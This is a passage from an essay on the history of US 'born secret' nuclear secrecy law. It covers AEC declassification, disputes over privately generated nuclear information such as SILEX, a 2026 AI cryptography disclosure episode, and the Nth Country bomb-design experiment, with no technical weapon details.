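Congress seems to have meant the secrecy to be automatic. In April 1946 nearly everything the definition covered was already secret, because the Army had classified it during the war. Hewlett argues that the definition recognized this situation, in which information stayed classified until the AEC acted to release it. He calls this "the seed of the 'born-classified' concept". Wellerstein adds that the clause was the last of several awkward drafts. The drafters wanted the AEC to enforce secrecy but not to decide how far it went, so Congress set the limits itself.

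It is much less clear that anyone meant to cover ideas that private people had on their own. Wellerstein thinks Congress wasn't considering them, because the Act gave the government a monopoly over most nuclear technology and hardly any private work existed. The New York City Bar Association had reached a similar view in 1967, when it described Restricted Data as "born secret" and other defense information as "born free". It found no mention of private information in the reports, testimony and hearings on either the 1946 or the 1954 Act.

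Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, had complained to McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act didn't stop anyone from communicating military information "discovered or developed by private persons", so the committee had heard about this gap before it wrote "all data". But Patterson was describing a weakness in the old law, and Hewlett reports no senator who took up the point.

Soon after it began operating, the AEC asked whether the Act covered private work. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark replied that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whether or not the government sponsored it. He admitted that applying the Act to private work raised difficulties and suggested that Congress could remove any doubt with an amendment, perhaps by adding the words "whatever the source of origin". The AEC passed his letter to its congressional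 oversight committee, which took no action.

In the 1960s, when the AEC was drafting a regulation on private data, Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department questioned whether Congress had meant the Act to cover such data. He argued that controlling private people's information would have been a drastic step, and that he would have expected Congress to mention it where the Act explained its other domestic controls. Franklin Parks, an AEC lawyer, replied that the wording had to be understood in light of the public's fear, in 1945 and 1946, of losing "the secret of the bomb". Hewlett judged that Parks didn't strictly refute Barrett but did make the AEC's legal authority look stronger. The AEC never issued the regulation.

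Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House committee reprinted, found further evidence in the 1954 Act. Congress had added a sentence saying that the AEC had no power to restrict information except where some law granted it. The AEC asked Congress to remove the sentence because it feared losing "implied or inherent authority", but Congress refused. Cheh accepted that the definition of Restricted Data was broad enough to cover private information, but she thought there was considerable evidence that Congress had in mind information the government owned and controlled.

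Congress probably meant to keep information from the government's own atomic program secret until the AEC released it, and used words broad enough to cover everyone else without giving them much thought. The AEC read the words literally. Hewlett found that the agency relied on the born-secret idea from 1946 until it was abolished in 1975, though its staff almost never used the phrase.

### The AEC draws its own line

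At the start of 1947 the AEC inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents that needed review before publication. That year about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 of them and recommended releasing more than 1,000, according to Quist. Most of these documents were evidently harmless, but at that rate reviewing the whole collection would have taken more than a century.

It was quicker to open whole subjects, so that new work in them never became secret. The AEC began cautiously with radiation instruments, particle accelerators, certain chemical processes, and medical and health research. In August 1948 it opened all of mathematics and instrumentation and nearly all research in the physical and biological sciences. It excluded work that involved the fission process, weapons, or the properties of elements above atomic number 90. The atomic number is the number of protons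 in the nucleus, which is 92 for uranium and 94 for plutonium. In practice, these exclusions meant that nobody could do unclassified research on uranium, plutonium or reactor development.

The AEC listed the open subjects in its *Guide to Unclassified Fields or Topics of Research*. A subject qualified if work on it had a "low probability" of producing classified information. Once an AEC office had approved a laboratory's list of subjects, the laboratory's director could release reports on them without sending each one to the declassification staff. More than half of the technical papers that AEC laboratories published in 1949 were released this way.

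Even in an open subject, officials could keep individual documents secret for bad reasons. Medical research was among the first subjects to open, but in 1947 and 1948 AEC officials told their classification staff not to release documents on wartime radiation experiments on humans. Their stated reasons included public relations and the risk of lawsuits. Quist calls this an apparently improper use of classification. It was easy because Congress had made everything secret to begin with, so officials only had to leave the documents classified.

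In 1950 the AEC summed up its policy in three principles:

- It should keep information about weapons secret, including their design, production and numbers.
- Basic science should be free, except where it relates directly to weapons.
- Until the world had international control of atomic energy, the United States should exchange no information with other countries about industrial uses.

For anything else, the AEC asked whether release would help the American atomic program more than a potential enemy's.

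The principle about basic science is close to McMahon's original line, with an exception for weapons. Congress had given up on drawing such a line, but the AEC could use one because it didn't need a definition that would hold up in court. It could list subjects one by one, revise the list as it learned more, and keep a doubtful subject secret for another year. It could also settle most disputes internally, because nearly all the researchers concerned worked for the AEC or under its contracts.

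In January 1952 the AEC sorted its outside research contracts into four categories, according to how likely a project was to produce secrets.

| Category | Expected results | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Essentially no chance of Restricted Data | Unclassified |
| II | Restricted Data possible, but not the aim | Could start unclassified |
| III | Information that the AEC could declassify | Not on the list of unclassified fields |
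| IV | Little chance of anything unclassified | Classified |

McMahon's bill would have sorted existing knowledge, whereas these categories sorted projects whose results nobody yet knew. Category II contradicts the born-secret idea in spirit, if not in law. A chemist in that category could begin in an open laboratory, and the work would become secret only if it led to sensitive results. The AEC accepted that a secret might arise in an unguarded laboratory, presumably because restricting access to every such laboratory would have held back too much good science.

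### From "adversely affecting" to "undue risk"

By 1953 American companies that wanted to build reactors were pressing for access to the technology. That December President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, a program known as Atoms for Peace. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed both private access and sharing abroad.

The 1954 Act slightly broadened the definition of Restricted Data. It added weapon "design" to manufacture and use, and it replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" so that the term could also cover fusion fuel. The change to the test for release was more important. The 1946 Act let the AEC release data only if publication could occur without "adversely affecting the common defense and security", whereas the 1954 Act required that publication not create "undue risk".

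A report on reactor corrosion might save American companies five years of work and a Soviet reactor team six months. Under a strict reading of the 1946 wording, the AEC had to keep such a report secret, because any help to a rival does some harm. James Beckerley, who ran the AEC's classification office until 1954, said it was hard ever to conclude that a release would have no adverse effect. The word "undue" implies that some risk is acceptable, so officials could weigh the Soviet gain against the American one and release the report.

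The AEC had been weighing risks and benefits in this way since at least 1949. It could have argued that a release which helped the United States more than its rivals improved national security overall and so had no adverse effect. The new wording made that generous reading of the 1946 Act unnecessary. The 1946 Act had listed only scientific progress as a reason to spread information, and in 1954 Congress added industrial progress, public understanding and the growth of technical knowledge.

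Congress also changed the foreign policy behind the law. In 1946 it had assumed that helping another country build reactors also helped it build bombs. In 1954 it allowed such help and relied on safeguards to stop other countries from diverting it to military use. As Quist points out, the United States accepted some risk that countries would use American reactors to make weapons.

### The reactor releases

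The AEC began releasing reactor technology in April 1955. Over the next ten months, 35 scientists and engineers at Oak Ridge reviewed 30,773 secret reports that might interest industry. They declassified 10,916 and lowered another 8,574 from Secret to Confidential. The lower level mattered because the AEC had just created a simpler clearance for Confidential data only, and had started issuing permits that let companies use Restricted Data in their civilian business. Companies could therefore read many reports that the public couldn't.

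The AEC also reviewed about 11,000 documents for a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, where the United States presented much of its reactor work. New guidance in December 1956 and February 1957 made nearly everything about civilian reactors unclassified, along with much about specific military ones. It did the same for almost all of the basic chemistry and practical technology for preparing reactor fuel and processing it after use, except for details specific to military reactors and reactors that make weapon material. About 80 reviewers then went through another 18,677 secret documents and declassified 9,076 of them. By January 1960, almost all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was also unclassified.

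Plutonium technology can be used for power or bombs, as Senator Johnson had warned in 1946. Quist writes that some of the information released between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries' weapons programs more than officials had expected, and that India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. In the early 1980s Congress gave DOE the power to restrict some of this information again, although it remained unclassified. Glenn Seaborg, a discoverer of plutonium and then AEC chairman, had defended the releases in 1965, arguing that other countries had their own scientists and uranium, and that if the United States refused to help them, less careful suppliers might. Seaborg was probably right that secrecy couldn't have stopped a determined country, but the "undue risk" test also depends on how much secrecy would have delayed that country and added to its expenses, which officials in the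 1950s seem to have underestimated.

### DOE's tally of what became public

In the mid-1990s DOE estimated how much atomic energy information the government had declassified in each area, and Quist reports the results.

| Area | Share declassified | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | About 50% | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | About 50% | 1993 |

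The order matches the AEC's priorities of 1950. It released basic science first, even before the 1954 Act relaxed the test for release, and weapon technology last. The figures are rough. A percentage of information doesn't show how valuable the remainder is, and the table leaves out naval reactors, which were still largely secret in 1972.

The 100 percent figure for basic science also depends on what DOE counts as basic science. The AEC's principle made an exception for science directly related to weapons. If DOE counted that science as weapon technology, everything left under basic science would be public almost by definition. Physics on the borderline remained secret after 1953. As late as 1970, the AEC treated some private research on laser fusion as Restricted Data because of its connection with hydrogen weapons.

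### Did whole branches of physics go dark?

The early history of Restricted Data came up again in a 2024 argument about AI. In a December interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen recalled telling Biden administration officials that they couldn't restrict the mathematics behind AI because it was already public. By his account, they replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War, that whole branches "basically went dark and didn't proceed", and that it could do the same to the mathematics of AI. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that his meetings with the officials took place that May and were key to his decision to endorse Donald Trump.

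Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz gave a narrower version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He remembered an official saying that the government had done this to nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of it was still classified. Horowitz said he didn't know what was classified, but he wondered whether the missing knowledge might explain why fundamental physics has, in his view, made so little progress since Einstein and von Neumann.

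Horowitz's version of the official's remark is largely accurate. Because of wartime censorship, the 1946 Act and the AEC's exceptions of August 1948, American physicists had to study the uranium nucleus in secret for several years. Much weapon and enrichment technology is still classified.

The government closed these subjects before and just after the Second World War ended, then reopened most of them during the Cold War, so Andreessen's version has the direction of change backwards. Physics research also continued while it was secret, since the AEC was paying for much of it. The subjects that stayed largely closed after the 1950s were mostly engineering, such as weapon design, uranium enrichment and naval propulsion.

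Horowitz's suspicion about fundamental physics is unlikely to be right, though it is harder to rule out completely because outsiders can't inspect what remains classified. American secrecy law never governed what physicists in Moscow or Paris could measure, so for an important law of nature to stay hidden this long, they would all have had to miss it or hide it too.

The government also had advantages in 1946 that it wouldn't have with mathematics. It had a special law from Congress, owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country, and controlled the work from uranium mines to finished weapons. A physicist who wanted to experiment with plutonium had to get it from the AEC and accept the AEC's rules. That monopoly weakened after 1954, as private companies began their own nuclear research.

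## Secrets made by private people: Scientific American, centrifuges, laser fusion and SILEX

In 1950, while the government still had its monopoly, a magazine article led to the earliest dispute over private nuclear information that Quist lists. President Truman had just decided to build a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. *Scientific American*, which Gerard Piel and two partners had relaunched in 1948, was running four articles on the subject. The second, by Hans Bethe, urged the country to reconsider. Bethe was a Cornell physicist who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs.

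### Bethe's article and the 3,000 copies

The AEC saw Bethe's draft because he had shown it to colleagues. According to a history in Scientific American, the AEC telegraphed the magazine to stop publication after the printers had already printed some of the issue. Piel, the editor, asked which passages were the problem. The AEC replied that any details could compromise national security. That answer had some logic, since marking a sentence as secret confirms that it matters, but it left Piel with nothing to correct.

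After a closed-door confrontation, the AEC allowed the article to appear with what the history calls "ritual deletions". The magazine cut several sentences, destroyed their printing plates and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. Donald Miller, one of Piel's partners, had remarked that somebody could piece shredded paper back together and suggested burning the copies, and the AEC's security men agreed.

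The deleted sentences were probably not secret. That April, The Press' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) reported that the editors hadn't thought they were, and Piel said that some of the deleted information had already appeared in print. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) called the statements "ostensibly unclassified" and mentioned an AEC order that may explain the deletions. The AEC had told its scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb, because people might think it had approved their remarks. If it objected to Bethe's article for a similar reason, it was concerned about who had written the sentences. Bethe's statements could show a foreign physicist which published ideas were worth pursuing, while a journalist's guess about the bomb would be of little use.

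The affair did little direct harm, since the article still came out. But Piel feared worse, because his magazine sold only a little over 100,000 copies and he thought someone at the AEC might leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy. So he took the story to *The New York Times*, which put it on the front page and defended him in an editorial. The publicity protected the magazine, but the FBI watched Piel more closely and later judged him disloyal when a government health journal wanted him as an adviser. He cleared his name on appeal. The FBI's reasons included his friendships and his membership of a left-wing party, so the Bethe article can't have been the only cause.

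### Four companies and the gas centrifuge

In the 1960s the AEC faced private research that could have produced new discoveries. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), AEC officials and contractors saw by about 1960 that a determined country could build a centrifuge plant in secret if it solved some complex technical problems. In 1960 the United States reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology classified.

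Four American companies were meanwhile doing centrifuge research under the access permits that let businesses use Restricted Data. In the mid-to-late 1960s the AEC asked them to stop, without going to court, and Quist records that all four complied. Refusing would have been difficult because the companies depended on the AEC for their permits. They lost the work they had done and any business it might have led to.

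It is hard to say what the country gained. Burr points out in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that the understanding of 1960 didn't prevent A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment program, from stealing centrifuge technology, which then spread to Iran and North Korea. So secrecy can fail even when several governments cooperate. But four more commercial projects could still have done harm, because each would have given thieves another target.

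Although the born-secret rule may apply from the moment of discovery, the AEC also had to find out about private work before it could ask anyone to stop. In 1972 it published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to report whenever they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, a later director of DOE's Office of Classification, told Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, that officials had a long history of approaching people in the private sector about such work.

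### KMS Fusion

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, reported his own discovery to the government. He worked on laser fusion, which aims to produce energy by firing powerful lasers at small pellets of hydrogen fuel. Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur, agreed to finance him, and their company became KMS Fusion, in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

When Brueckner told officials about his results in October 1969, they ordered him and Siegel to suspend the work immediately, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a talk by Wellerstein. The officials thought the idea was too close to the design of the hydrogen bomb and suspected Brueckner of profiting from what he had learned as a government contractor. When the two men persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail. Siegel told newspapers that the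 government was trying to silence his company.

Brueckner was more forgiving in hindsight, and in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) he called the AEC strict but reasonable. He and Siegel had taken their case to the commissioners, and Seaborg, the chairman, had decided to let them continue. Brueckner put the delay at only a few months, though Wellerstein noted that the letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

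The company probably lost more when the government relaxed its secrecy. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had been working on laser fusion in secret since 1960. In May 1972 the government let one of them, John Nuckolls, speak about it in public, and in September he published a paper in *Nature*. Anyone could now enter the field, so KMS lost most of its lead. Brueckner remembered being upset that Nuckolls could publish things that classification had kept out of Brueckner's own papers. The AEC was deciding when a private company could speak while paying a laboratory that competed with it, which is a bad arrangement even if every official acted honestly.

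Patents gave the company little protection in the meantime. Brueckner applied for one in July 1970 and received it in October 1981. Secrecy may explain part of that delay, since *The Hottest Story Ever Told?*, a New York Sun editorial, says the government classified Siegel's applications.

But secrecy didn't ruin KMS. The lasers of the time weren't powerful enough, and by 1974 Brueckner could see that his calculations had missed something important. Siegel had a stroke in March 1975 while asking a congressional committee for support, and died the next day. The company survived by working for the government. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) found that the company had fulfilled its 1976 and 1977 contracts and made unique contributions to manufacturing fuel pellets.

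It is also unclear how private the information was. The government paid for Brueckner's early calculations, although Scienceline names the Defense Department as the source and Brueckner remembered an AEC contract. He had also learned how the hydrogen bomb worked as a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953. He believed the laser idea was his own, but told Wellerstein that this knowledge had in some sense affected his early designs. Wellerstein said in his talk that knowledge "walks around with people". A rule that exempts private ideas but protects government secrets would require someone to work out which parts of a physicist's thinking came from secret work.

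### The 1998 rule and SILEX

None of these disputes produced a written procedure. DOE adopted its first rule only in 1998, after public interest groups had objected to any classification of private information. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), the rule allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing. DOE must also announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

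The Secretary first used the rule on June 26, 2001. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, and USEC, an American enrichment company, had acquired it. The process was reputedly cheaper than existing methods, but it could also serve a weapons program, so officials wanted to protect the details. The announcement described the secret only as "certain privately generated information" about an innovative enrichment process. A DOE official called the procedure "non-adversarial", and the owners didn't contest it. They may have given up little, since companies normally keep the details of a promising industrial process from competitors anyway. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the information seems to have been developed without American government money or secrets.

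The rule is still in force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary can't delegate the decision, and the public notice must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. The notice doesn't have to give any details, so a reader of the *Federal Register* can learn that a determination exists without learning what it covers or whether it was sensible.

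For ordinary new information, the regulations list questions for the director of the Office of Classification to consider, including whether the information is already apparent to knowledgeable people, whether it would help another country or terrorists make a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The director can't classify information if there is "significant doubt" about the need to do so. The section on private information doesn't repeat these tests, so it is unclear whether they bind the Secretary. But nobody may classify information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and Siegel would surely have cited the rule against restraining competition.

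The rule is also hard to reconcile with the born-secret reading, under which the information is already secret and the Secretary has nothing to classify. Quist makes the same objection to other parts of the 1998 regulations. One could say that the Secretary only recognizes a secret that already exists. The rule more naturally means that private work is unrestricted until the Secretary classifies it, but a regulation can't repeal a statute, so a careful lawyer would hesitate to rely on that reading.

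SILEX wasn't the only private technology that DOE classified. Secrecy News called it unique, then published a correction because Weston-Dawkes recalled at least one other case, involving a different kind of laser enrichment. He gave no date in the published account, so the case may have come before or after 2001.

### Should the government keep the power?

The main argument for abolishing the government's power over private nuclear information is that it restricts free speech by letting the government silence people who have taken nothing from it. In 2001, Secrecy News could name only one other law with a similar reach over private information, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which applies to patent applications. Critics consider the power over private nuclear information unconstitutional, but judges have had little chance to decide the question because almost everyone has complied and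 the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive* before any higher court ruled.

KMS also had to ask permission from an agency with its own program in the same field, and a company in that position can't easily tell whether a decision was made for security or commercial reasons. Fear of such treatment could also discourage inventors from reporting their work, which is the opposite of what the AEC wanted in 1972.

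The case for keeping the power is that the danger is the same whoever paid for the research. An enrichment process that makes a hidden plant easier to build would help a weapons program just as much if it came from a company as from a federal laboratory. Without the power, officials would need the owner's cooperation to keep the process secret. They could use the Invention Secrecy Act if the owner applied for a patent, or buy the process and classify it as government property, but an owner who wanted to publish could decline to apply or sell.

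This argument is fairly strong for enrichment and weak for articles like Bethe's. An unpublished industrial process has few owners, and keeping it secret can still delay a rival. Censoring sentences that are already partly in print achieves much less, and it interferes with political debate, which Bethe's article was plainly part of. A narrower law that covered only unpublished production technology and required prompt review by a judge would keep most of the security benefit. The 1998 rule makes the decision to classify more visible and harder to make casually, but the department that wants the secrecy still makes it.

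### Cryptography in December 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Researchers normally publish weaknesses so that others can stop relying on flawed methods. Anthropic followed this custom in July 2026 with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks its researchers found with an AI model. Neither attack affected systems in use.

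The companies handled later findings differently. On December 3 *The New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to a summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, from the Trump administration, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

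On December 5 the two companies said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026).

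The companies were more like Szilard's circle in 1940 than like SILEX's owners. They had found something dangerous and chose to withhold it, though no law like the Atomic Energy Act compelled them to. They could also later decide to publish, which Silex Systems couldn't lawfully do with its classified details. But the government was less open about its part than it had been with SILEX. DOE had to put its SILEX decision in writing and announce it, whereas the public learned of the NSA's reported request from leaks and had no signed decision to examine or challenge.

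Because neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, people online were claiming within days that widely used encryption had already collapsed and that banks would soon be exposed (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The secrecy can be temporary, since the companies and the NSA want everyone to move to newer methods that don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Once most users have moved, publishing the findings would mainly endanger old messages that someone had recorded and stored. The details of an enrichment process, by contrast, stay dangerous for as long as people can use enriched uranium in bombs.

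## How far public physics takes a newcomer: the Nth Country Experiment and the student designers

The government's power over private nuclear work achieves little if outsiders can get the same results from a library. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing how far a newcomer could get using library sources. Four countries then had nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried about the "Nth country", any of the unknown number that might follow. President Kennedy had warned the year before that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

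Livermore's project became known as the Nth Country Experiment. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from two heavily censored reports and a few related papers, which the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has collected and described. Some retellings name the wrong sponsor. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, corrected a newspaper that had called it an Army project, and Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) credits the Pentagon, but Livermore belonged to the civilian AEC.

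### Three physicists and a library

Livermore wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources alone, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The rules called for a "militarily significant" explosion, a term they did not define, and for a weapon that would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs.

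The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from Illinois, and gave them a year, but they needed longer. Robert Selden, from Wisconsin, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at Livermore. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of part-time work, and the experiment ended with a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967.

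The participants could read anything unclassified and could use the laboratory's computers. Selden later described going to the library, looking under every subject that seemed relevant and finding more by chance. They had two decades of published research in nuclear physics, reactor technology and explosives to draw on. Nautilus points out that much of it came from the Atoms for Peace program, so the experiment partly tested what the AEC had released in the 1950s. The participants also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which Groves had called the biggest secret.

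They had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing. James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the final report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. This made testing easier for them than for a real country, which would have to build the equipment and would sometimes get a wrong answer, as Bothe did with graphite.

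The participants may not have been perfectly isolated. They reported possible security leaks, some in the open literature and some at Livermore. Government reviewers deleted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether any leaks helped them.

All three men also needed clearances for weapon design information, even though nobody would give them any such information, because their own results would be Restricted Data under the born-secret rule.

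### Did the design work?

The participants chose to design a plutonium weapon of the kind used at Nagasaki. They admitted that they could have finished a uranium weapon of the Hiroshima kind much sooner, but they thought the plutonium design had more potential and found it a more appealing problem. In a critique for the final report, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain remarked that a government might care more about quick results than appealing problems. The three years are therefore a poor estimate of the shortest time a newcomer would need.

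Good evidence suggests that Livermore considered the experiment a success. In the briefings that followed, Frank told officials that only two facts about it were unclassified: the participants had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. A State Department notice for one briefing called the design "workable". Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling the participants that their weapon "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

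Eby and Germain were less impressed, and thought that confidence in the expected size of the explosion was "unwarranted". Livermore's calculations, made with computer programs that the participants couldn't use, disagreed with some of the participants' figures. Wellerstein, whom the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes, concluded in 2012 that nothing in the censored report implied that anyone except the participants expected the design to work as planned. The museum treats the outcome as undetermined.

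The record of Frank's briefings, which the government released later, weakens Wellerstein's doubt, though "success" is a loose word because nobody had defined a militarily significant explosion. The favorable and unfavorable judgments are also compatible, because a design can be good enough to explode powerfully even if its designers cannot reliably predict how powerfully. Dobson and Selden learned whether their design would work only after their last briefing, when a man with access to secret calculations told them. An Nth country would have had nobody to ask, so it would have had to test the weapon or trust its own figures.

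Some accounts also make the participants sound less qualified than they were. Stober (2003), who interviewed Dobson and Selden, presents them in *No Experience Necessary* as postdocs "with no nuclear knowledge". When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they couldn't. Livermore was strict about whom it hired, and he ranked all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

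The public version of the report supports only the conclusion that a few very good physicists, starting from open literature, reached a design that experienced weapon designers took seriously. Outsiders can't check the design because the Department of Energy withheld most of it, along with the main conclusions. It also withheld the entire bibliography, although every publication in it was unclassified, presumably because the list would show a newcomer which of many thousands of publications were worth reading. Burr found this caution hard to fault. But the National Security Archive thinks reviewers of the second report went too far by withholding facts that the department had already released, and it has appealed.

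### John Aristotle Phillips's term paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton junior with far less training, tried something similar. He needed a good grade in a seminar on arms control taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. He also hoped to persuade the government to guard plutonium better by showing that an average student could design a bomb on paper. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson quote him as writing, "If I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could." The Pennsylvania physicists of 1945 had also wanted to make a political point, and according to Physics Today they deliberately lectured on subjects in which none of them was an expert.

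Phillips collected what he could from public sources and filled at least one gap with a guess. Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, that Dyson was enthusiastic and that the paper got an A. The paper's message was that no real secrets were left. Dyson agreed that this needed publicity, and he and Phillips went to the press. The French and the Pakistanis then asked Phillips for a copy, and he politely refused.

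It is much less clear how American officials reacted. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute, but they don't name an order or an official. Time also called the paper classified and reported that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips. IFLScience's *The FBI Once Confiscated A Student's Paper For Designing A Nuclear Bomb* reports that the FBI took the paper. Lange mentions none of this and writes that the Pakistanis only telephoned.

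No official record of a decision to classify the paper seems to be public. The claim that officials classified it also fits the law badly. If Phillips had worked out real weapon design information, it would have been classified automatically under the born-secret rule, without any decision by officials. He also didn't need their permission to write the paper. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1980, after hearing DOE witnesses, that the government could neither punish private citizens for possessing Restricted Data nor require them to submit their work for clearance. Giving the Pakistanis a copy would have been riskier, since Phillips would arguably have had reason to believe that a foreign nation would gain an advantage.

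Officials may have asked Phillips or Princeton not to circulate the paper, much as the AEC had asked the centrifuge companies to stop work, and people retelling the story could easily have turned such a request into a claim that the paper was classified. This is a guess, however. The paper may have contained Restricted Data, but nobody seems to have shown that the government ever made a decision about it.

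Phillips's paper is also weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment about how far public physics can take a newcomer. Dyson's grade suggests the design was plausible, but people argued for months about whether it would work, and there is no known official verdict.

### What a design on paper leaves out

Neither Phillips nor the Livermore physicists had to produce nuclear material, manufacture a weapon or set one off. The Livermore team assumed that its imaginary country already had a supporting laboratory and a complex of weapon factories. An appendix to the report identified plutonium production as the main expense. It estimated that the necessary plants would cost about $60 million, in the prices of the time. Running them would cost about $10 million a year, including the salaries of several hundred people, so three part-time physicists were a tiny part of such a program.

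This helps explain why there are nine nuclear powers today rather than 15 or 20, even though the experiment succeeded. Many capable countries chose not to build weapons, so the small number doesn't show that design is hard. It does suggest that a design was never the main thing most of them lacked. Burr considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier.

The participants drew a more worrying lesson. Selden thought that even a terrorist group could build a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Wellerstein thinks the experiment is probably useless as evidence about terrorists, partly because of the gap between designing a weapon on paper and building one. Selden concedes most of that point by setting his condition, since a group that met it would already have overcome much of what the experiment left out.

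### Skill that texts don't carry

Some scholars argue that turning a paper design into a working device is even harder than these costs suggest. The chemist Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know how to do but can't fully put into words. In the 1930s, for example, physicists could read many papers about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but those who tried to build one often failed without help from someone who had worked with its inventor.

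*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applied this idea to bombs. Drawing on the history of weapon programs and designers' recollections, it argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the skill would die with the people who had it, and nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. A country could still build them again, but according to a 1995 article about the argument in The Independent, doing so would resemble the original invention and be much harder than people commonly think.

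Frank had told audiences something similar in the 1960s. He recalled that after the war many people believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

The historical cases give this argument some support. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis describes Livermore's beginnings in the 1950s. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed badly, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb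 design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up its program.

None of these cases isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. Livermore's designers were inexperienced, but they were also deliberately trying something different from what Los Alamos had built. The Soviet Union spent those four years creating an entire nuclear industry, which would have taken a long time however skilled its designers were. The Pakistani case depends on news reports. Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and claims only that it makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on.

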